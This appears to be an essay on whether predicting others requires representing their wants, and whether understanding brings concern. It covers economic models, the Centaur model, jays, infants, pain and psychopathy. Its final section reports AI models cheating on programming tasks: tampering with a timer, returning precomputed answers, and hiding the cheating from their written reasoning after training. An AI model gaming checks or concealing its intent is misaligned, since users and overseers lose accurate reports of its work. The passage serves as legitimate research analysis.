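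Nobody in their data had received a school subsidy, just as none of Train's workers had taken BART. But a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and children's wages varied from place to place. If parents in a village where a child can earn 100 pesos keep fewer children in school than parents where a child can earn 60, the difference reveals something about how they weigh schooling against money. A subsidy of 40 pesos in the first village makes school as cheap, compared with work, as it already is in the second. (It also makes the family richer, which the model has to allow for.)

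Todd and Wolpin reported that the predicted effects tracked the experimental ones. This is stronger evidence than BART provides, because the experiment isolated the subsidy's effect and they did not use the outcome in the estimation.

They also used the model to look for a better subsidy, and found one predicted to produce more schooling for about the same money. The experiment tested only the payments the government chose, so it could not have been used to find this subsidy or confirm its effect. The prediction depends on parents' preferences staying the same when the subsidy changes, as Robert Lucas assumed for changes in economic policy, and on parents treating a peso from the government like a peso of their child's wages.

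Both studies support the idea that representing preferences helps prediction when conditions change. But both forecasters needed only the rate at which people trade one thing for another, such as how much the driver would pay to save time, and neither study compared its model with one built just as carefully but without preferences.

### Ten million choices

Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is such a rival, or close to one. They made it by further training Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts covering 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. The experiments included gambles, memory tasks and games in which people learn which of several options pays best. Each transcript described the task in words and recorded what the person chose at each step.

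Binz and colleagues did not build an account of what people want into their model, though many of the cognitive models they compared it with have one. For instance, a model of gambling may include a number for how much more someone dislikes losing £10 than she likes winning it.

The test under familiar conditions used the same experiments Centaur had been trained on, but different participants. Centaur predicted their choices better than the specialised cognitive models did in nearly every experiment. If accurate prediction required an explicit component for preferences, Centaur should not have outperformed those models.

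The researchers also tested Centaur on a known task with a new story, a known task with an extra option, and a set of logical reasoning problems unlike anything in its additional training. They reported that it still predicted people's responses well. This result challenges the representation claim more than success on familiar tasks does. However, Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and what they do to get it. Centaur may therefore well represent preferences even though nobody designed a component for them.

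Centaur's critics changed the conditions more drastically. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory task and found that it could repeat strings of digits far longer than any normal person can remember, so it had not learned a basic limit of human memory. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some of its tasks with an order to choose a particular option. A person who understood the order would obey it, but Centaur often kept giving the answers people had given under the original instructions.

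The second result suggests that some of Centaur's success comes from behaviour rules. Participants in the original experiments made their choices to earn points or to do what the experimenter asked. A model that represented those goals would predict different choices when the instructions changed. But these tests cover only a few tasks, and the critics mainly objected that Centaur is a poor theory of the mind. It could still be the best available predictor of the next choice in a familiar experiment.

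### Machines that model other agents

Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried both kinds of predictor for decades. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the methods. The oldest, from 1951, is a pure behaviour rule in which each player in a game assumes that her opponent will choose each move as often as he has in the past. Other methods try to reconstruct the opponent's utilities or recognise the plan behind his actions. Early methods usually assumed that the other agent's behaviour was fixed, to simplify the problem, and Albrecht and Stone still listed changing behaviour among the open problems.

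In the same year, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind tried to get a machine to learn the whole skill from observation. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a neural network, ToMnet, trained to predict what small artificial agents would do next as they moved around a grid. Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. One part of ToMnet summarised an agent's past behaviour, another summarised its actions so far in the current episode, and a third used both summaries to make predictions. The network was given everything the agents did but not the rewards they were pursuing.

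ToMnet learned to infer the goals of agents that planned their routes. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to say where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out. The right answer is where Sally left it, so the child has to base the prediction on Sally's false belief rather than the marble's actual location.

The simplest experiment is more useful here because its agents had no preferences. Each had a fixed probability of moving left, right, up or down, or staying put. In one population, nearly every agent had one move that was much more likely than the others, while in another the probabilities were more even. After seeing an agent move left once, an ideal observer who knew its population would give another left move a probability of 96% in the first population and 25% in the second. ToMnet's predictions were close to the ideal observer's.

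The same kind of network could therefore learn to predict agents with or without goals. Its summary of an agent's "character" recorded whatever was useful for prediction, which was sometimes a goal and sometimes only a habit. We cannot tell which from the accuracy of its predictions alone.

When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the network on one population of agents and tested it on another, it predicted the new agents' behaviour as though they belonged to the first population. For example, a network trained on agents with consistent habits would predict that an erratic agent would keep moving left after a single move left. Training on a mixture of populations helped because the network learned to identify which kind of agent it was observing.

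In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that a theory of mind should be most useful in rare situations, where there is little behaviour to learn from. This is the usual argument for representing preferences, but he says that if a machine also learns its theory of mind from observation, it is not obvious how the theory can make up for missing observations. The same problem arose when McFadden's model was used to predict how people would feel about walking through a station car park.

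Cuzzolin also cites Tomer Ullman's 2023 finding that language models failed theory of mind tasks after trivial alterations to the tasks. This finding may not hold for today's models.

There are newer results on what accuracy can conceal. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, asked when it is safe for a machine to act on its guesses about its teammates. They argue that no accuracy score can settle this, and their first reason is the cost of mistakes. If a correct guess gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *L*, a machine that is right with probability *a* gains on average when

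*a* − (1 − *a*)*L* > 0, that is, when *a* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If a mistake loses twice as much as a correct guess gains, the machine has to be right more than 67% of the time. If it loses five times as much, the figure is 83%.

The harm a mistake does also depends on which rules are confused. In one test, a coordinator assigned twelve simulated workers to tasks after guessing which of ten hidden rules each worker followed. Some of the guessing programs were right only 42% to 53% of the time, well below the accuracy the formula seemed to require. Acting on their guesses was still better than doing nothing in 33 of the 35 cases, because they usually confused rules that led to similar tasks.

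Their second reason is that several observers may make the same mistake. Suppose two observers are each wrong 20% of the time, and a team fails only if both are wrong. The team fails 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always err together. Beaumaster and Schrater tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Each player followed one of two conventions for what a hint meant, and language models had to work out from a transcript who followed which. For players who had received a hint, the error rate ranged from 32% for the weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, to 11% for the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.15% if their errors had been independent.

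Some players had received no hint, so the transcript contained no evidence about their convention. For these players, the models mostly answered "A", the convention that came first in the instructions. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of the two conventions, the models still mostly answered "A", although it now meant the opposite. The models would have been right about many of these players by luck.

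Beaumaster and Schrater's results are a reason not to treat accuracy as proof that a predictor has understood anyone, although they weren't testing whether a machine represents what its teammates want, and a convention about hints isn't a want. They also give an example of a crude rule that beat people's judgment. In the negotiation game Diplomacy, players who had to say whether each message was a lie judged 91.4% of messages correctly, but they would have judged 94.9% correctly if they had believed every message.

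### What the jay's mate has just eaten

Animals cannot read instructions, so it is harder to attribute their successes to the wording of a task. Male Eurasian jays feed their mates during courtship, and Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues used this habit in a 2013 study. Like people, jays tire of a food they have eaten a lot of and prefer something else. The researchers let a female eat her fill of either wax moth larvae or mealworms while her mate watched, then let him choose which of the two to feed her.

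The males tended to offer the food that the female had not just eaten, but only when they had been able to see her meal. This is evidence that they were not just responding to her reaction when offered food, because a female who was sick of mealworms might have shown it whether or not her mate had seen her eat them. The researchers also ruled out that the males were following their own appetites.

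In a 2014 follow-up, the males first ate a meal of their own. When a male and his mate wanted different foods, his own appetite biased his choices towards what he wanted but did not fully determine them.

The results come from fewer than ten pairs of captive birds, and the researchers claimed only that jays may be able to attribute desires. A male could also produce the same results by following a simple rule of giving his mate something other than what he last saw her eat. He might have learned this rule from the times she refused more of the same food, or inherited it from ancestors whose mates did better on a varied diet.

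Jays hide food and steal each other's stores, so a jay would benefit from knowing what an onlooker wants. Some experiments suggested that jays use this knowledge to protect their food, for example by hiding more of what the onlooker is already full of. In 2021 Piero Amodio and colleagues reported five experiments on this, including attempts to repeat the earlier ones. They found little evidence that the birds took account of what the onlooker wanted or could see.

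These failures don't directly contradict the courtship study, since a bird might track its mate's appetite without tracking a thief's. But the researchers said their results raised doubts about the reliability of the earlier findings on hiding food, which came from similarly small groups of birds.

### Broccoli and crackers

In 1997 Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik tried a similar test on 159 children aged 14 or 18 months. Each child had a bowl of raw broccoli and a bowl of crackers, and nearly all preferred the crackers. An experimenter tasted both foods in front of the child. For some children she looked delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli, and for the others she did the reverse. Then she held out her hand and asked for some more.

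When the experimenter had shown that she liked broccoli, about 69% of the 18-month-olds who gave her something gave her broccoli. The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, which they preferred themselves. Repacholi and Gopnik concluded that by 18 months, children understand that someone else may want something they don't.

The 18-month-olds tended to give the experimenter crackers when she had liked the crackers, so a desire to keep the crackers for themselves does not fully explain why they gave away the broccoli.

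A more serious possibility is that children are following a behaviour rule. A child who gives people whatever they last smiled at will pass the test without understanding that the woman wants something. By 18 months, most children have seen adults smile at a food and then take more of it. In a 2018 paper, Ted Ruffman and colleagues re-examined the task and questioned how much it shows about children's grasp of other people's desires.

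If the younger children had only been applying a rule about smiles, there is no obvious reason why their own taste for crackers should have affected their choice. It looks more as if they were trying to give the woman something nice and used their own preference as a guide, as the hungry jays seem to have done. But they may also have found it hard not to reach for the food they liked.

### Telling a rule from an attributed desire

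In a 2003 discussion of chimpanzees, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk explained why such experiments so rarely settle the question. An animal can only infer that another animal wants food from what it sees, such as a meal, a smile or an outstretched hand. A rule that goes straight from what it saw to what will happen next will therefore give the same prediction. Adding another cue to the experiment doesn't help, because a sceptic can propose another rule that uses that cue.

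However, rules become unwieldy when there are many of them, as the psychologist Neal Miller pointed out in 1959 in a discussion of thirst in rats. Suppose hot weather, dry food and salty food can each make a jay thirsty, and that a thirsty jay flies to the water bowl, takes a wet grape over a dry nut, and drives rivals away from a puddle. An observer who linked each cause directly to each effect would need 3 × 3 = 9 rules. An observer who represented her thirst would need 6, three linking the causes to thirst and three linking thirst to the effects. With ten causes and ten effects, the numbers would be 100 and 20.

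The two observers also learn differently, which an experiment can test. Suppose the female eats a new kind of blue pellet that is very salty, and her mate sees her fly to the bowl and drink. The next day she eats blue pellets again, and he can feed her either a wet grape or a dry nut. If he has only separate rules, none of them connects blue pellets with grapes, so he should do no better than chance. If he represents her thirst, he should choose the grape the first time.

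A sceptic could answer that the male has combined two rules, one linking blue pellets to the bowl and another linking the bowl to grapes. To rule this out, the experimenters would need a red pellet that makes the female visit the bowl for a reason other than thirst, such as washing a sticky beak. A male who relied on the bowl would choose the grape after either pellet, while one who represented her thirst would choose it only after the blue one.

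Only each male's first choice would count, because after that he could learn from the female's reaction. This makes small samples a serious problem. If seven males each chose at random, six or more would choose the grape about 6% of the time, so even that result would not be very convincing.

Another design uses the subject's own experience. In 1998, Cecilia Heyes proposed a test in which a chimpanzee wears goggles that it can or can't see through, then meets a person wearing the same goggles. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks ran a similar test with infants in 2008. Babies who had tried on an opaque blindfold became less likely to look where a blindfolded adult was facing, while slightly older children who had tried on a trick blindfold they could see through became more likely to do so. Both groups had learned what the blindfold did by wearing it, not by watching other people wear it.

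To test for desires in this way, experimenters could let the male eat blue pellets and become thirsty, but not let him see another bird eat them until the test. If he then saw his mate eat some and brought her a grape, he could not be using a rule learned from watching her. He might still associate blue pellets with wet food, so the experimenters would also have to check what he chose for himself after watching her eat. If he took the nut for himself and gave her the grape, that would be hard to explain unless he kept track of what *she* wanted. He would not have to be thirsty himself at the time.

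Even then, the experiment would show only that one predictor represents wants, while the representation claim says that every accurate predictor must. To support that claim, researchers would have to compare predictors that have had the same practice but differ in whether they represent wants. Machines are easier to use for this than jays, because designers can control everything the machines are trained on. A network that had learned nine separate rules might predict the familiar birds as well as one that had learned a single variable for thirst. If only the second network could predict what a bird would do after her first blue pellet, that would be good evidence that a predictor needs to represent wants when conditions change.

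## How accuracy and concern go together in people and machines

Pearce could say that the trickster who robs the widow doesn't fully understand her. Psychologists can't test this directly, because nobody has completely understood another mind. But they can check whether people who read others more accurately also care more about them, and whether indifferent people make more mistakes about others. They can also study people who have some understanding of a feeling they lack, such as those who have never felt pain.

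### Imagining someone's view and asking for it

The usual advice for understanding someone is to put yourself in their place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 people to predict the results of experiments on this advice. About 68% expected people who imagined themselves in someone else's place to be more accurate than people given no special instructions, and 16% expected them to be less accurate.

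The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In fifteen, participants looked at pictures or videos of strangers and tried to name the emotion in a face or posture, tell real smiles from fake ones, or spot lies. In the other ten, they mostly predicted what a partner or a stranger would think of things like films, jokes and hobbies. In every experiment, the researchers told some participants to imagine being the other person. Across all the experiments, these participants were slightly less accurate than the rest, by 0.23 standard deviations. This means a typical participant who was told to do this did worse than about 59% of those who weren't.

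The exercise did make people less self-centred. In a task like the Sally-Anne test, Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one while Vicki is out. Participants had to say how likely Vicki was to look in each container. Those who imagined being Vicki were less inclined to say red, where they knew the violin was. But people who stop assuming that others think as they do have to assume something else, which may be no more accurate. In an older study that Eyal and colleagues cite, married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had given their own.

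The last experiment involved 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Someone guessing at random would get about three exactly right.

| How the predictor prepared | Exactly right, out of 20 | Right by their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Used any method they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Wrote about a day in the partner's life, as if they were the partner | 3.95 | 13.48 |
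| Asked the partner about the statements for five minutes | 8.60 | 14.80 |

The difference between 4.90 and 3.95 could be chance, although the people who imagined their partner's day were also further from the right answer on average. Asking clearly worked, and other participants who asked about only half of the statements improved on that half but not on the rest. Those who had asked seemed to have little idea how much it had helped.

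Everyone in these experiments was already trying to work out what someone else thought, so the results don't show whether prediction requires representing minds. They do suggest that accuracy comes mainly from information, which people can collect whatever their motives, as the trickster does.

Imagining another person's experience may increase concern more than accuracy. Eyal and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which it led people to report more empathy and show less prejudice. If those results are right, people can become kinder without becoming better informed. This weakens the everyday evidence for Pearce's view, because someone who pictures another person's pain and feels moved may be responding partly to something she made up.

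### Rating a cow's mind before eating beef

Indifference might still make people less accurate, if they avoid noticing what they don't want to act on. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, tested this on 120 students who had agreed to eat whatever food the researchers gave them. Each student rated, from 1 to 7, how much a cow or a sheep had mental capacities such as pain, fear and planning. Later, everyone wrote an essay about how farm animals become packaged meat, with the food they expected to taste afterwards on the table. Some expected roast beef or lamb, and others an apple. Then they rated the animal they had written about, which was not the one they had rated before.

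The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among the students who expected meat, but hardly changed among those who expected an apple (4.40 to 4.38).

Nobody knows the correct rating for a cow, so this experiment can't show that the students who expected meat became less accurate. Perhaps 4.03 is closer to the truth. But both groups had the same information, and what a student is about to eat is not evidence about what cattle feel. The students who expected meat therefore seem to have changed their view for a bad reason, though only by about a quarter of a point.

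In another study, Bastian and colleagues described two animals to 66 meat-eaters, one going to another paddock to graze and one going to an abattoir. The grazing animal got an average rating of 4.30, and the animal going to the abattoir got 4.08. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated this study with 959 meat-eaters and found a smaller difference in the same direction, 4.81 against 4.66. Both teams described the grazing animal first, so the second rating may have been lower for an unrelated reason, such as boredom. The tasting experiment had a check on this, the students who expected an apple, but Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that experiment.

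In a repeat of a survey about 32 kinds of animal, from gorillas to houseflies, people were less willing to eat the animals that they thought had more of a mind. Across the animals, the correlation was −0.45, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Across participants, however, it was only −0.06, so people who attributed more mind to animals in general were hardly less willing to eat them. They were somewhat more inclined to think that eating animals was wrong, with a correlation of 0.24.

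This looks like evidence that people can recognise that an animal has a mind and still eat it. However, Jacobs and colleagues excluded vegetarians, the people most likely to have acted on that belief. Each participant also rated only eight of the animals, which makes the comparison between people rather noisy.

Bastian and colleagues attribute their results to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes. People who like animals and also like beef can reduce this discomfort by deciding that cattle don't feel much. In the tasting experiment, students whose ratings fell further did report a less negative mood, although the correlation was weak.

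If this explanation is right, it gives Pearce some support, because people would have no reason to play down a cow's mind unless recognising it put pressure on them. But on this explanation, the pressure comes from a concern for animals that they already had. Someone without that concern could describe the cow's terror accurately and still eat beef untroubled.

The explanation also predicts that people who feel closer to animals will deny animal minds more strongly when reminded of slaughter, because they have more conflict to resolve. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, found no sign of this in the first of their two studies. They concluded, however, that people who are more committed to eating meat deny animal minds more strongly.

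Judgements of human pain are easier to check than judgements of a cow's mind, because patients can say how much they hurt. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* describes a comparison of pain ratings by heart patients and their nurses. The nurses' ratings were right 60% of the time, too low 27.6% of the time and too high 12.4% of the time. An evaluation of thirteen studies found that health professionals were more likely than patients' relatives to underestimate pain. Relatives may be more accurate because they care more, but they also know the patient better and haven't spent the day with people in worse pain.

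### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain provide a natural test of the sharing claim, since they can break a bone or burn a hand without feeling pain. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked twelve of them to judge other people's pain and compared their answers with those of people who feel pain normally.

The patients did about as well as the others at rating how painful described events would be, and were about as likely to see pain in a face. They did worse with videos of people being injured in which no one's face or voice showed pain. Their ratings were lower and more variable, and they found the videos less upsetting.

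These patients know a great deal about pain without having felt it, but they miss something that other people learn from their own experience. A defender of the sharing claim can point out that the claim is about *full* representation, and that the videos show the patients' representation is not full. But the patients' mistake was about how much an injury hurts. They might have corrected it without feeling any pain, by studying a list of injuries and typical pain ratings, as a doctor learns which kinds of kidney stone hurt most.

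It is also unclear that this gap makes them care less. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, describes a later brain-scanning study by Danziger's team in which people with the condition saw pictures of others in pain. Two brain regions that respond to such pictures in other people also responded in them. *Pain suffering and the self* notes that these patients feel distress at images of bodily damage. Their distress can't be a copy of a pain they remember. Activity in a brain region doesn't necessarily indicate concern, though, since the same region may be active when someone is merely startled.

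Danziger and colleagues found in 2006 that patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy rated others' pain higher, but they found no such relationship in the comparison group. Perhaps people who can't rely on their own experience of pain need to care about others in order to notice how much they suffer. That would fit Iris Murdoch's view that loving attention helps people see each other accurately. But with only twelve patients, one or two unusual people can change a correlation a great deal. The questionnaire also measures how empathic people think they are, and someone who likes to think of herself as sensitive may give high pain ratings for that reason alone.

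Researchers can also temporarily dull pain in people who normally feel it. Earlier experiments had found that a sham painkiller, which relieves pain only because people believe in it, also lowers their ratings of other people's pain. This suggests that people use their own pain system to judge other people's pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* reports a more precise test, in which researchers put a sham painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 people and then showed them pictures of injured left and right hands. If people understood an injured right hand by producing a faint copy of the pain in their own, the gel should have reduced their empathy specifically for right hands, but it did not. A null result from a sample this size can't rule out a small effect, but people may share the general unpleasantness of someone else's pain rather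 than the particular sensation.

Experiencing a lot of pain does not guarantee concern for others either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that chronic pain made people with these injuries less inclined to respond helpfully to others. They presumably know what pain is like as well as anyone. But constant pain is exhausting, and exhausted people may have less attention for others even if they understand them just as well.

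### Pain that doesn't matter and touch that belongs to someone else

Even if someone has to feel pain to understand it, she might not mind it. *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?* (Goldstick, 2023) discusses a 1948 report on ten dying patients who had lobotomies (operations that cut connections in the front of the brain) to treat pain that nothing else relieved. Afterwards they said they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it. They come close to Lewis's imaginary madman, who feels pain and has no wish to be rid of it.

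Goldstick thinks that a sensation nobody minds is not what we call pain. It may be just like pain in every other way. If he is right, the patients had lost part of what pain is like, and Pearce can accept everything they said. The psychologist Ronald Melzack and the neurologist K. L. Casey took a similar view of soldiers in the Second World War who had severe wounds but wanted no medication. Some researchers thought these soldiers had the sensation without the usual reaction, but Melzack and Casey thought that "nonpainful pain" made no sense and that the soldiers simply felt no pain from their wounds. (They complained as loudly as anyone about a clumsy injection.)

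The patients' reports don't settle this, because both sides accept that the patients called it pain and said they didn't mind it. Lobotomies also made many people generally apathetic, so the patients may have stopped minding most things.

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow damage to the brain's insula, are a more precise case. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who could recognise painful stimuli but did not pull away from them or react to threatening gestures. Their lack of reaction to threats suggests that more had changed than their experience of pain. The philosopher Colin Klein has argued that people with asymbolia no longer care about their own bodies in the usual way. If he is right, even people's own pain moves them only if they already care about their bodies, which counts against the idea that understanding a cow's pain would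 create concern for the cow. But six patients with different injuries are weak evidence for a theory of pain, and these observations don't show how well the patients judged pain in others.

Pearce's model of full understanding was mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel touches they see on others. In 2007 Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward tested ten people with this condition. The researchers touched them on one cheek while they watched someone else being touched, then asked where the real touch had been. The participants made mistakes when the touch they saw did not match the real one, which is good evidence that they were not making the sensations up. They also scored higher than other people on questions about emotional reactions to others, but not on questions about working out what others think.

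In 2016 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested a larger group and found no heightened empathy. Others have found it. In 2019, for example, Kalliopi Ioumpa and colleagues reported that 18 women with the condition gave away more money in an economic game than a comparison group did. This fits Pearce's prediction that people who feel what others feel will treat them better. But the condition may not be the cause of their generosity, because people who think of themselves as unusually sensitive may be both more generous and more likely to volunteer for a study of it.

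Mirror-touch synaesthesia also probably doesn't give anyone access to another person's feelings, because the sensation comes from what the synaesthete sees. A synaesthete watching a dentist work on a numb jaw would probably feel something the patient didn't, and some report feeling a touch when they see someone touch an object. They can also be wrong about their own bodies, as the mistakes about the cheeks show. A mind that shared others' feelings in this way could be kinder than an ordinary one without being more accurate.

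### Psychopathy

Many people think that people with psychopathy, who are often callous and manipulative, understand others perfectly well but do not care about them. If this is right, they are the best human evidence that someone can understand others accurately without concern for them. Psychologists usually assess psychopathy in offenders with a checklist completed from interviews and records.

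In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men as they watched videos of one hand caressing, hurting or pushing away another. The researchers also touched the participants' own hands in these ways to find out which brain regions responded when the men felt it themselves. When the men simply watched the videos, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the comparison group. The difference became much smaller when the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the videos felt.

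The offenders therefore seem to have been able to respond to others' feelings, but not to have done so spontaneously. This is uncertain because a study of this size would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. A man who follows the instruction may also be imagining the slap on his own hand, without thinking much about the person who received it.

Lindsay Drayton and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2018, using a task about what people see. They showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls. If the figure faces two dots and has a third behind it, the prisoner sees three dots, but the figure would see only two. Most people take longer to say how many dots they themselves see when the figure would see a different number. They seem to take in the figure's view even though it is irrelevant.

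Prisoners with more psychopathic traits showed less of this slowing, but they did about as well as the others when asked what the figure could see. Prisoners who showed less interference from the figure's view tended to have more assault charges.

This task may not measure whether people take in another's point of view. In 2014 Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the cartoon figure with an arrow, which has no point of view, and found much the same slowing. Perhaps people just look where the figure or the arrow points. If so, the prisoners with more psychopathic traits may have been better at ignoring irrelevant things, rather than worse at taking in another person's view.

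Results are less dramatic on tests that ask directly about other people's thoughts and feelings. Song and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of about 40 studies and more than 7,000 people found that those with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on such tests. A small correlation allows many exceptions. At −0.2, for instance, about 44% of people with above-average psychopathic traits would still be better than average at reading others. The correlation also doesn't show whether the traits or the poorer performance came first. Someone who cares little about others may pay them less attention, and so get less practice at reading them.

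On one reading of this evidence, psychopaths, like the trickster, know what others want but give it little or no weight. The prisoners could work out another person's view when asked, and many people with psychopathic traits do well on the tests.

On another reading, psychopathy involves a subtler failure of understanding. A man who can work out that his victim is terrified, but does so only when a psychologist asks, may not represent her terror when he hits her. His indifference would then come from a gap in his picture of the situation, much as Pearce supposed. A defender of the sharing claim could add that people with psychopathic tendencies may feel less pain themselves. *Pain Processing in a Social Context and the Link with Psychopathic Personality* mentions a study that found a higher pain threshold in them. But that can't fully explain their callousness, since people who have never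 felt pain can be distressed by other people's injuries.

Fraud is hard to explain on the second reading. A violent man may hit someone without thinking about her, but a man who spends months gaining a widow's trust has to think about what she wants nearly every day. If he has psychopathy, his problem is probably not that he fails to think about her wishes, though he might still fail to picture how she will feel when the money is gone.

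Researchers could separate the two readings by asking offenders to estimate how much a loud noise would distress another person, checking the estimates against that person's own report, and then letting each offender pay a little money to prevent the noise. If offenders who had just given accurate estimates paid as much as other people, their usual indifference would look like a failure to think about others. If they paid much less, their indifference would look like a lack of concern. Meffert and colleagues measured brain responses but not what the offenders would have given up for others.

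Even the clearest result would be better evidence of how understanding affects people than of what reason requires. The weighing claim is about rational agents, and people with psychopathy are often impulsive and bad at planning. Pearce could say that they understand their victims and are irrational not to care. But people who understand without caring would still be a problem for his other answer, that anyone who doesn't care can't have understood.

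### Language models that can state what the user wanted

Impulsiveness is not an obvious explanation when a language model does something its user would not want. In June 2025 METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, reported that recent models sometimes cheated on its programming tasks. Asked to make a program run faster, one model instead found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. When METR asked whether the user had wanted this, the model answered no.

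Training had rewarded the model for high scores, so it is not surprising that it produced one. The example is relevant to the weighing claim because the model apparently had the information about the user's wishes and acted against them. METR took this as a sign that the problem was not a failure to understand what users want.

But the model answered METR's question after it had cheated, and it had a record of what it had done. A second model that had never worked on the task could read the same record and give the same answer. So the answer shows that the model could work out the user's wishes when asked, but not that it represented those wishes when it altered the timer. Similarly, the prisoner can say what the cartoon figure sees but may not take it into account unless someone asks.

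The text that some models produce before acting is better evidence. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI examined a model that wrote out its reasoning as it worked on programming tasks. Before cheating, it often wrote that it would get around the tests instead of solving the problem. This suggests that the difference between passing the tests and doing the work affected what it wrote. It is less clear that the user's wishes did, since someone can plan to get around a speed camera without thinking about what the government wants.

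Baker and colleagues then trained the model not to write such plans. It kept cheating but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore a kind of self-report, and like the lobotomy patients' words, it can change without a matching change in the underlying process.

Researchers can examine and alter a language model's internal activity while it acts, which they can't do with a prisoner. They could look for a signal that tracks whether the user would approve of a piece of work. To check that it tracks approval and not just the score, they would need tests such as tasks where the user would prefer a slow program that works to a fast one that only appears to work. If the signal was absent while the model cheated, the model would be like a man who hits someone without thinking about her, and if it was present, the model would be more like the trickster.

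Researchers could then make the signal stronger or weaker. If the model cheated just as often, it would be representing the user's wishes but giving them no weight. If it cheated less when the signal was stronger, it would satisfy the weighing claim, even if a high score often outweighed the user's wishes.
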